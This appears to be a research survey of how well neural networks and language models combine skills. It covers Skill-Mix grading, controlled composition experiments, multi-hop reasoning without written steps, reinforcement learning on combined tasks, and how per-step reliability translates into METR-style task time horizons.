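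The improvement on four and five skills goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only sets as large as those in the training text. Another result supports their prediction about complex text. LLaMA-2's success rate on sets of four skills from the full list was 11 percent after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills, but 1 percent after training on about 10,000 texts with only one or two.

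With the common skills removed, even models that also trained on about 1,000 texts with four skills got full marks on only 6 percent of five-skill combinations from the full list. Their pretraining text might have contained 11 percent of these combinations, so the ones they got right may not have been new to them.

### How reliable are the graders?

Absolute scores on Skill-Mix depend heavily on the grader. Under the original rules, the largest LLaMA-2 model got full marks on 28 percent of skill pairs when GPT-4 graded it, but 90 percent when it graded itself. It also graded smaller LLaMA-2 models leniently and sometimes misread the instructions, for example by taking "complex question", the name of a fallacy, to mean any complicated question.

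Yu and colleagues also asked five researchers to grade five of GPT-4's texts. GPT-4's grades differed from the human average by about as much as the humans differed from one another. LLaMA-2's grades were almost as close to the human average, even though it is a far more lenient grader overall. Five texts were evidently too few to tell a strict grader from a lenient one.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* also used Claude 3 Opus as a grader, which provides better evidence. Claude gave the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 full marks on 57 percent of three-skill combinations, compared with 33 percent from GPT-4. Both gave full marks on 29 percent, so Claude confirmed most of GPT-4's full marks. Fine-tuning also produced a large improvement under Claude's grading, so the improvement can't be explained by GPT-4 giving higher marks to texts that resemble its own.

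Grading errors are a bigger threat to the claim about six skills. If GPT-4 wrongly gave full marks to 3 percent of its own faulty texts, it would score almost 9 percent with three attempts per combination, even if all its texts were faulty. GPT-3.5 scored zero on four and five skills, which suggests that such errors are rare. But GPT-3.5's texts usually lacked several skills, and a grader is more likely to overlook the absence of just one.

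### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), which compares how well models use a skill in a question about that skill alone and in a long task that mixes several. All eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did worse in the mixed tasks, with drops of 4 to 10 percent. The largest models lost only a few points, while smaller ones lost more. Models did worse even on skills they had nearly mastered. Combining skills therefore remains difficult for them, though some of the loss may come from the length of the tasks, and nobody has shown that these combinations were absent from the training text.

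Models have a similar problem combining skills that involve different kinds of input. In *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025) tested open models on tasks that require two skills in sequence, each tied to a kind of input such as text or images. The models didn't combine the skills as well as they could have.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that was poor at modus ponens and statistical syllogisms. The researchers trained a new token for each skill separately. With both tokens in the same request, the model used both skills with high accuracy on 50 test questions, although it had never trained on them together. Unlike with the GPT-4 estimate, we know how the model learned each skill. But a statistical syllogism, an inference from what is usually true, is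 already close to modus ponens, so this pair was easy to combine.

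## When do networks generalise to new combinations in controlled experiments?

Networks generalise to new combinations when their training covers every part often enough, in combinations that link all the parts together. A small share of the possible combinations can be enough. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Researchers who generate the training data know exactly what it contains, whereas Yu and colleagues could only estimate which skill combinations GPT-4 had seen before they tested it on Skill-Mix. Researchers using artificial tasks can also identify each task by its own code, so a badly worded request can't cause a failure.

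### Writing out the intermediate results

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply functions to strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Most of the functions were substitution tables, which might replace every A with a D and every B with an F. Each input listed five functions to apply in order, followed by the string. Each position in the list had its own four functions, plus the option of leaving the string unchanged, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of functions.

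When the training examples showed the string after every step, transformers trained on 30 to 100 sequences handled all 3,125 possible sequences almost perfectly. This is less surprising given that the 20 tables have only 200 entries in total. A network that has learned those entries and can find the next function in the list can work through any sequence. Fifty random training sequences use each table about ten times.

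When the transformer had to produce the final string without the intermediate ones, it failed on new sequences even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. It also failed on new pairs of substitution tables, applied one after the other, after training on 500 of the 625 pairs. But when Ramesh and colleagues paired a substitution with a rearrangement of the string, it succeeded on new pairs after training on only 250 of 625. They suspect this was easier because a substitution changes which symbols appear, while a rearrangement changes only their positions.

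Part of the difficulty is that a network that answers at once has to do every step in a single pass through its layers. If it applies function F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can do F and then G, but it needs second copies to do G and then F. This can't fully explain the difficulty, because each function always had the same place in the order in these tests.

LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, failed even with the intermediate strings. After training on 50 sequences, several LSTMs were almost perfect on those sequences, but none got more than 28.8 percent of the symbols right on new ones, where guessing would give 10 percent. LSTMs lack attention, the mechanism that selects earlier tokens to use. In a one-layer transformer, attention picked out the next function and the symbol to apply it to.

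The transformers trained on one function at a time did poorly on sequences of four or five functions. When functions could also appear in positions where they never appeared in training, there were about 4 million possible sequences, and no training set the researchers tried was enough for success on all of them. The transformers had learned each function partly in connection with its usual positions.

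### Choosing parts from a longer list

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks by choosing up to K modules from a list of M. Each module is a table of numbers, Θ. A task gives each chosen module a strength *z* between 0.5 and 1, adds the modules up, and uses the total to turn 16 input numbers *x* into 16 output numbers *y*:

$$y = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k} z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big)$$

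All tasks share a final table, Ω. An ordinary network without attention receives *x* and a description of the task, and must produce *y*. The number of possible module choices grows roughly as M^K.

The researchers held out between 12.5 and 99.9 percent of the tasks. With the held-out share fixed, performance on those tasks improved as they added modules or allowed more modules per task. The calculation below suggests one reason. It counts only sets of exactly six modules, ignores the modules' strengths, and assumes that 99 percent of the tasks are held out.

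| Modules | Possible sets of six | Sets left for training | Training sets that contain a given module | Training sets that contain a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,008 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 24 | 134,596 | 1,346 | 336 | 73 |
| 32 | 906,192 | 9,062 | 1,699 | 274 |

When the list of possible combinations is longer, holding out the same share leaves far more training tasks and more examples of each module. Even the network with 80 training sets would be trained on nearly every pair of modules, so only larger combinations would be new to it. Holding out 99 percent of the sets is therefore an easier test than holding out 99 percent of the pairs.

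A better measure is the number of training tasks a network needs before it does well on the rest. Redhardt and colleagues defined doing well as reaching an R² of 0.95, where 1 means perfect answers and 0 means no better than always giving the average. The number needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They take this as evidence that the number needed grows more slowly than exponentially in K, but they measured it only for K of four, five and six, so the trend could change for larger K. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than ordinary networks.

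Larger networks also did better on held-out tasks, provided there were enough training tasks. They could plausibly have done worse, because a larger network can memorise more instead of learning a general rule. The result held for six ways of describing the task, including a written instruction and a set of worked examples. When tasks combined up to three of 16 modules, R² reached at least 0.95 for all six.

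### A compact solution exists

Memorising every combination would take a network that grows exponentially with K. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a much smaller one is enough. To get within an error of ε on every task in the family, a network needs a number of neurons of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

The proof builds the network. It first adds up the chosen modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. It then has to multiply the total by the input. Ordinary neurons can't multiply two numbers directly, but

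$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2}{4}$$

and a row of neurons can approximate a square with short straight lines. With *n* lines between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), which is where the 1/√ε comes from. The remaining steps cost the same for any M. So doubling the number of modules at most about doubles the neurons, while the number of sets of six grows at least 64-fold. Adler and Shavit's lower bound doesn't rule this out, because all these combinations follow one rule.

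The theorem proves that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues leave that question open, but suggest that training tends to favour simple solutions, which would explain their results. Training doesn't always find a solution that exists, though. Ramesh and colleagues proved that a transformer can apply a whole sequence of functions without writing out the steps, but the transformers they trained on 2,000 sequences didn't learn to do this.

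### What the training combinations must cover

A network can't learn a part that never appears in its training data. Even when every part appears, the network can still lack the information it needs.

Suppose a restaurant's bills show only the total price of each meal. At lunch it serves soup or pasta with cake or fruit, and at dinner it serves fish or steak with ice cream or pie. If both lunch mains cost £1 more and both lunch desserts cost £1 less, every total would stay the same, so we can't work out the price of soup with pie from these bills, however many we see. We could work it out if we also had one bill for a lunch main with a dinner dessert.

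Redhardt and colleagues prove a similar result for their tasks. If one group of modules never appears together with the rest, different sets of modules can produce identical training data but different answers on tasks that mix the two groups. In their experiments, performance dropped when a module was missing or when the groups were disconnected. It also dropped when a few modules were especially rare, but not when a few were especially common.

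Variety in the training data also matters. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and tested them on pairs absent from training. With three values of each property and one training pair for each value, accuracy was 60 to 80 percent lower on new pairs, and four times as many images didn't close the gap. This was close to inevitable, because if every red object in training is a square, a network can name both properties from the colour alone, and more red squares won't correct that.

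In their experiments with more pairs, which are more informative, networks trained on less than about 10 percent of the pairs did no better than chance on new ones. With 25 to 75 percent coverage, accuracy reached 60 to 80 percent, and with higher coverage it exceeded 90 percent on most datasets. The other experiments needed far less coverage. One reason may be that these networks had to discover colour and shape in the pixels, whereas Ramesh and colleagues gave every function its own token. Another may be that the test pairs never appeared in training, whereas most pairs within Redhardt and colleagues' held-out sets did.

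With high coverage, the networks represented a red square roughly as a direction for red plus a direction for square. Uselis and colleagues proved that if this structure is exact and the directions are independent, two training pairs for each value are enough to recognise all the other combinations, as long as the pairs link all the values together. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that would be 200 pairs out of 10,000. The hard part is therefore learning the representation. Large pretrained image models, including OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, had this structure only in part. The best model exceeded 90 percent on some properties in every dataset, but no model did so on all of them.

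### When adding up the parts isn't enough

A model can fail to generalise to new combinations even when its representation separates the parts perfectly. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) studied kernel models, which keep their representation fixed and train only the final step that weighs the features. Very wide networks can behave almost like kernel models. The researchers assumed that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

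Their main theorem states that such a model responds to a new input by adding up one value for each part, and one for each partial combination that appeared in training. If an input has two parts and the pair is new, only the parts are left:

$$f(z_1,z_2) = f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$$

A model that scores a pair by adding a separate value for each item can add two numbers or judge which of two things is larger, but it can't reliably judge whether two things belong together. Suppose cats go with kittens and dogs with puppies, and a high score means a match. The scores for cat–kitten and dog–puppy have the same total as those for cat–puppy and dog–kitten, because both totals contain the same four values. So the model can't score both matches high and both mismatches low.

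When a combination has three parts, the model can also use pairs it has seen. In one task, a context determines which of two features gives the answer. The model can solve this for a new pair of features if it has already seen each feature in each context. Partial combinations are therefore useful, and training on sets of six supplies many of them. Writing out intermediate results helps for a related reason. Each step in Ramesh and colleagues' task uses only one function and the current string, even when the whole sequence is unfamiliar.

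Lippl and Stachenfeld also found two ways to fail at tasks that a kernel model can solve in principle. One they call a memorisation leak. When the model learns to add numbers, it attributes part of each training answer to the particular pair, and that part is missing when the pair is new. Its answers on new pairs are then too small by a factor

$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

where S is the share of the representation devoted to each single number, and *p* is how many of the numbers appeared with every other number in training. With S = 0.4 and *p* = 1, the factor is two thirds, so the model answers 4 when the sum is 6. With *p* = 4, it answers 5.3. More coverage reduces the error without removing it.

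The other failure is learning a shortcut. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone gave the right answer for two thirds of the training examples. Many models relied on the context and got every new combination wrong.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained several kinds of deep image networks, which, unlike kernel models, change their representations. These networks also gave sums that were too small, and they scored below chance on the hardest context task. The theory therefore describes more than kernel models, but the researchers didn't test it on large language models, and they note that other ways of learning could overcome the limits it describes.

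### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A network that fails a test may still be able to combine the parts. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The generators learned a concept sooner when it made a bigger difference to the pixels, so increasing the contrast between red and blue made them learn colour faster.

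Early in training, a generator asked for a small blue circle drew something close to one of the circles in its training data. After about 6,000 training steps, it could draw the new circle if the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request or strengthened the direction for blue inside the network. Neither method worked much earlier. With ordinary requests, some generators succeeded only after about 8,000 steps, and others didn't succeed during the experiment.

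Park and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of celebrities. A generator trained without pictures of women in hats didn't produce them on request even after 2 million steps, but it did when the researchers intervened on its activations. Incomplete labels made generalisation worse. When the researchers removed the word "red" from more and more descriptions of red triangles, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones, because the generator had learned red as part of the concept of a triangle.

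### How far do these results carry over to language models?

The need for varied combinations in training probably extends to transformers that learn from examples in the prompt. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of the GPT-2 type to continue a mathematical curve from such examples. One model trained on five simple waves, and the other on four of them and the sum of two. With more than 30 examples in the prompt, both were almost exact on single waves, but the average squared error on combinations was 0.049 for the first model and 0.0015 for the second. Training on one combination had improved predictions for most of the others.

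Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on the curves, even though it had already trained on an enormous amount of text. In translation and software tool use, training on mixed tasks also helped language models with tasks they hadn't seen. This agrees with the fine-tuning experiments in the previous section, where practice on single skills hardly improved LLaMA-2's ability to combine three.

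The effect of rare parts is more worrying for the idea that concepts compound. In Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, the skills a larger model adds are rarer than those a smaller model already has. If rarity hurts in language as it did in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, the newest concepts will be the hardest to combine, and the number of useful combinations will grow more slowly than a simple count suggests. More text would partly offset this, since even a rare concept can appear thousands of times in trillions of tokens.

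Language is also much less tidy than these tasks. In the tasks, a module makes the same contribution to every combination, but "red" refers to different colours in "red wine" and "red hair". Nobody can list all the parts of ordinary text and check whether its combinations link them. However, Uselis and colleagues counted adjectives and nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, and found that most pairs never occurred.

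One result from controlled tasks has a counterpart in large image generators. When Redhardt and colleagues' networks handled new combinations well, a simple linear model could identify the chosen modules from the networks' activations. The researchers then asked four image generators for odd scenes, such as a panda with melons for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of scene whose parts were easier to identify from their activations. This is only a correlation, and some scenes may be hard to draw and also have parts that are hard to identify.

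The benefit of size is less certain to carry over to language models. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks got better at new combinations while the training tasks stayed the same. But they acknowledge several studies in which the gap between handling the parts and combining them didn't close as language models grew. Some of those studies tested chained facts, where a model often has to work out the intermediate result without writing it down, much as in the tests that Ramesh and colleagues' transformers failed.

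## Do gains compound when a task is a chain of steps?

Gains in reliability compound over a chain of steps, but only in a limited sense. Halving a model's error rate per step about doubles the length of task it can complete. Models do much worse when they have to finish the chain in a single answer without writing down the intermediate steps. The length of task that leading models can complete has grown far faster than lower loss would explain, so most of that growth probably comes from post-training.

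### Two facts and one answer

Answering "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two steps. The model has to recall that Steven Spielberg directed the film, and then that he was born in Cincinnati. If it answers immediately, it has to do both in one pass through its layers, and it can fail even though it knows both facts. For example, it may identify Spielberg only after passing the layers that store his birthplace, when it can no longer look the birthplace up.

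In 2022, Press and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the models consistently failed on such questions even when they could answer both halves separately. The share of questions where this happens is called the compositionality gap. The 2025 paper tested newer models on a wider range of tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, and also found a gap.

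A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps, because its training text may have mentioned *Jaws* and Cincinnati together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Models could still answer some kinds of question and did much better when the intermediate result was a country than when it was a year.

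*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) avoids the doubt about training text by using 100,000 invented people like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, with a friend and an enemy added for each. Small models trained on short biographies of these people answered up to 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1 percent of questions that combined facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

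The researchers then added two-step statements to the training text, but only about some of the people. With the best of nine mixtures, the model correctly answered 76 percent of two-step questions about those people and still 1 percent about everyone else. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1 percent for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

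Facts from ordinary text seem easier to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they sometimes succeeded when one was a real fact they already knew, possibly because a real fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, including some where it is part of a longer chain.

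### Longer chains without written steps

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training such chains need. They invented 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as teacher and instructor, trained a small GPT-2 model on all the links plus a sample of questions, and tested it on new questions. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that gave more than 80 percent accuracy.

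| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed after practice on shorter chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

The number of questions required grew exponentially, by a factor of 10 with each further step, while the number of possible questions grew by a factor of 20. More questions were needed because of the number of combinations, rather than the length of the chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four steps.

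The last column shows how much it helped to train on short chains first and add longer ones later. Mixing all lengths from the start brought only modest gains. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for a similar task. A broad class of learning methods, which can model ordinary training, needs exponentially growing data or computing time if it sees only the longest chains, but only polynomially growing amounts if the training data also includes shorter ones. The proof covers mixed lengths as well as a gradual progression, so it suggests a larger benefit from mixing than Yao and colleagues found in their experiments.

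Yao and colleagues also looked inside the trained network. They could read each intermediate person from its activations, with earlier steps in shallower layers and later steps in deeper ones. Replacing the activations that held an intermediate person changed the answer, so the network was really using them. A chain handled in this way needs more layers as it gets longer. They proved that, under certain conditions, a network with L layers, width *d*, H attention heads and *p* bits of precision needs

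$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

for chains of *k* steps in the worst case. This is a very weak limit in practice. With GPT-2's width of 768, its 12 heads and 16 bits of precision, it would permit a single layer to handle chains of more than a million steps. The evidence that depth matters for short chains therefore comes from the experiment.

A network could also need far fewer layers. Wang and colleagues construct one that handles *k* steps in log₂ *k* + 1 layers, so eight steps take four layers. One layer works out single steps from every possible starting point, the next joins them into pairs, and the next joins the pairs into fours. This requires a great deal of parallel computation, because the network also computes results for starting points that the question never uses.

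The best recent evidence from a leading model is informal. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Subramani wrote 24 prompts and told two OpenAI models to answer immediately, checking that they had used no reasoning tokens. In one set of questions, the models had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain capital's airport is named after the inventor. Each row below adds a step to the description of the capital.

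| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can chain at most roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, and Sol two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. The results come from one author trying a few questions repeatedly, so they don't give a reliable average, and Astra may sometimes reach an answer without taking every step. Subramani doubts that Astra had seen the questions in training, because he made many of them up.

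He suspects that Astra does better because it passes its activations through some of the same layers more than once. That would make a fact stored in an early layer available again after the model computes an intermediate result. Subramani reports that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. Either way, the result shows that large models don't always fail on familiar facts the way small models fail on invented people. But accuracy still fell sharply within a few steps.

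### Writing the steps down

A model that can write out intermediate steps before answering can avoid most of this difficulty. Once it writes "Steven Spielberg", the name is part of the input for the next token, and the rest of the question needs only one more fact. The network can reuse the same layers for each step, so its depth no longer limits the length of the chain. Ramesh and colleagues' transformers succeeded on new sequences of functions for the same reason. If the model trained by Karmim and colleagues could write down the friend's name, and recalled each fact 97 percent of the time, it should answer about 94 percent of two-step questions correctly instead of 1 percent.

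There is a theoretical reason to expect a large difference. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer answering in one pass can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can, even if its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input. Most computer scientists believe that such circuits can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. A model can do this if it writes down the new order after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that, with enough written steps, transformers can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

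These theorems are about arbitrarily long inputs, so they don't rule out Astra sometimes answering four-step questions immediately. They also show only that suitable parameters exist. In practice, though, writing out steps helps a lot. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked for the sum of the numbers for several words. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100.

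### Can reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to use written steps well. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this mostly favours solutions the model could already find. With enough attempts at each problem, the base models in their experiments solved at least as many as the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

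In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues found instead that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had previously used only separately. They tested this in a controlled artificial setting.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of practice problems. Yuan and colleagues used combined tasks, while in *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained models on separate mathematical skills. Accuracy on those skills often rose above 69 percent, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on single skills may not be enough, whereas practice on combined tasks improves the single skills too.

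Even training on combined tasks doesn't always help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve several small algebra problems in a row, using each result in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems greatly improved accuracy if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, it didn't improve accuracy, even though the model could solve each problem separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

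A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. Suppose a model solves a chain once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts at each problem. On more than 99.8 percent of problems, there would be no correct attempt to reinforce. Yue and colleagues would then be right about the starting point. But once a model can sometimes complete chains of two steps, reinforcement learning can extend that ability to chains the model almost never completed before.

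*Composition-RL* (2026) gives figures for models trained on pairs of problems and tested on chains of three. In each pair, solving the second problem required the answer to the first. The researchers compared these models with models trained on the original, separate problems.

| Parameters | Accuracy after training on separate problems | Accuracy after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
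| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The smallest model trained on pairs did about as well as a model 3.5 times its size trained on separate problems. But not all of this improvement has to come from a new ability to combine the parts. If the three parts were independent, a rise in the smallest model's accuracy on each part from 74 to 89 percent would be enough to explain the improvement.

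In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied what carries over from training, using models that had to combine given numbers into an expression with a given value. After reinforcement learning, the models solved problems with more numbers than in training, using arrangements of brackets they hadn't practised. They learned balanced expressions such as (2 + 5) × (1 + 4) before deeply nested ones. They remained weak at expressions nested to the right, such as 2 × (5 + (4 − 1)), perhaps because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the 2 before writing the rest. The difficulty of a chain can therefore depend on its structure as well as its length.

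### How reliability becomes length

Writing the steps down removes the limit on depth, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. Under the chaining claim's assumption of independent errors, and if the model never repairs one, it completes H steps with probability p^H, where *p* is its accuracy per step. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task it completes half the time:

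$$p^H = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

The approximation holds when errors are rare. For other success rates, we replace 0.5 with the rate we want.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
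| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, but the gain would look very small on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that such tests can give the illusion that progress is slowing. If a model's economic value depends on the length of the tasks it can complete, further investment may be worthwhile even when accuracy per step hardly rises.

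They describe the growth in length as exponential. Because length is inversely proportional to the error rate in the formula, it grows exponentially over time only if the error rate shrinks exponentially over time. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, length grows as a power law with the same exponent. Chaining therefore makes slow progress on errors more valuable, but it doesn't speed up that progress.

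Their measurements of leading models in 2025 show that small differences in accuracy can matter. They asked models that wrote out their reasoning to add up a list of numbers, and lengthened the list until accuracy fell below 80 percent. The last column is the accuracy per step that the formula implies.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
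| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled lists 18 times as long as Gemini's, though its implied advantage per step was less than 0.2 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the numbers are added one at a time, but Sinha and colleagues point out that one can also add parts of a list separately.

### When errors lead to more errors

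Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant by having models keep a running total over many turns. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up that word's number in a list in the prompt, and added it to the total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out their reasoning.

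All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. The best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had still made a mistake in more than half its tasks by turn 15. Its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on, because it started well above the constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn that would produce this result.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so the length of the conversation alone hurt them. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after an error-free history. But all of these models did worse as the number of mistakes in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may happen because the models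 learned to continue text in the way it is already going, even when it is full of errors.

However, self-conditioning can't explain the early failures at turn 15. That test counts a task as failed after the first mistake, so no earlier mistake could have caused the failure. The decline before that mistake must have another cause, such as the longer context. Self-conditioning matters more in ordinary work, where a person or model can often repair a mistake and continue.

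Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning didn't show self-conditioning, even when every previous answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also have helped that their reasoning from earlier turns was removed from the context. Removing earlier turns from the history helped the other models too, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, including simulated shopping, but they caution that doing well on running totals doesn't guarantee doing well in real work.

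### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

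METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days, which is about sevenfold growth a year. On METR's older set of tasks, it doubled every 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. A single model's estimated horizon therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, but growth was fast on both sets.

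METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model solves nearly all of these, its time horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, depends on the few longest tasks or is longer than any of them. If there were ten of these longest tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50 percent could easily solve anywhere from two to eight. METR could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

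### Is the failure rate constant?

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in 2025. Suppose that a model has a fixed chance of failing for every minute a task would take a person. If its horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

This is p^H with minutes in place of steps. A language model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete tasks of about 5 hours 80 percent of the time, and tasks of only 14 minutes 99 percent of the time. Employers who need high reliability could therefore use it only for tasks much shorter than its horizon. Under this formula, a language model would also need no new skills to complete longer tasks, and would only have to make fewer mistakes per minute.

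If Ord's curve is right, the task lengths for 50 and 80 percent success should grow at the same rate. A comment on *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says they have historically. But any curve that keeps its shape as the horizon grows, including METR's S-curve, would give the same result. The two curves differ more for long tasks. If they agree on the lengths for 50 and 80 percent success, Ord's curve gives a 0.4 percent chance of success on a task eight times as long as the 50 percent length, while the S-curve gives 7 percent.

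A more serious objection is that a model may fail because it can't do a task, not because it slips. Suppose it always solves half of the four-hour tasks and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 50 percent, the same as under Ord's constant failure rate, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases. With a constant failure rate, though, ten attempts at any of these tasks would almost certainly include a success, whereas this model would still fail the half it can't do.

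The running-total experiments also conflict with a constant error rate, because accuracy fell over time. Falling accuracy would make long tasks harder than Ord's formula predicts, while an ability to notice and repair mistakes would make them easier. These two effects could partly cancel, so the formula could fit well even though its assumption of a constant rate is false.

### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

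The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects horizons to grow faster over time. It argues that moving from one-day tasks to two-day tasks takes more new skills than moving from one month to two. A model that can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes over a month may already have nearly all the skills it needs for two months. Each doubling of the horizon should then be easier than the last. The group also argues that a model with every human skill could handle tasks of any length that people can, so at some point its horizon would have no fixed limit.

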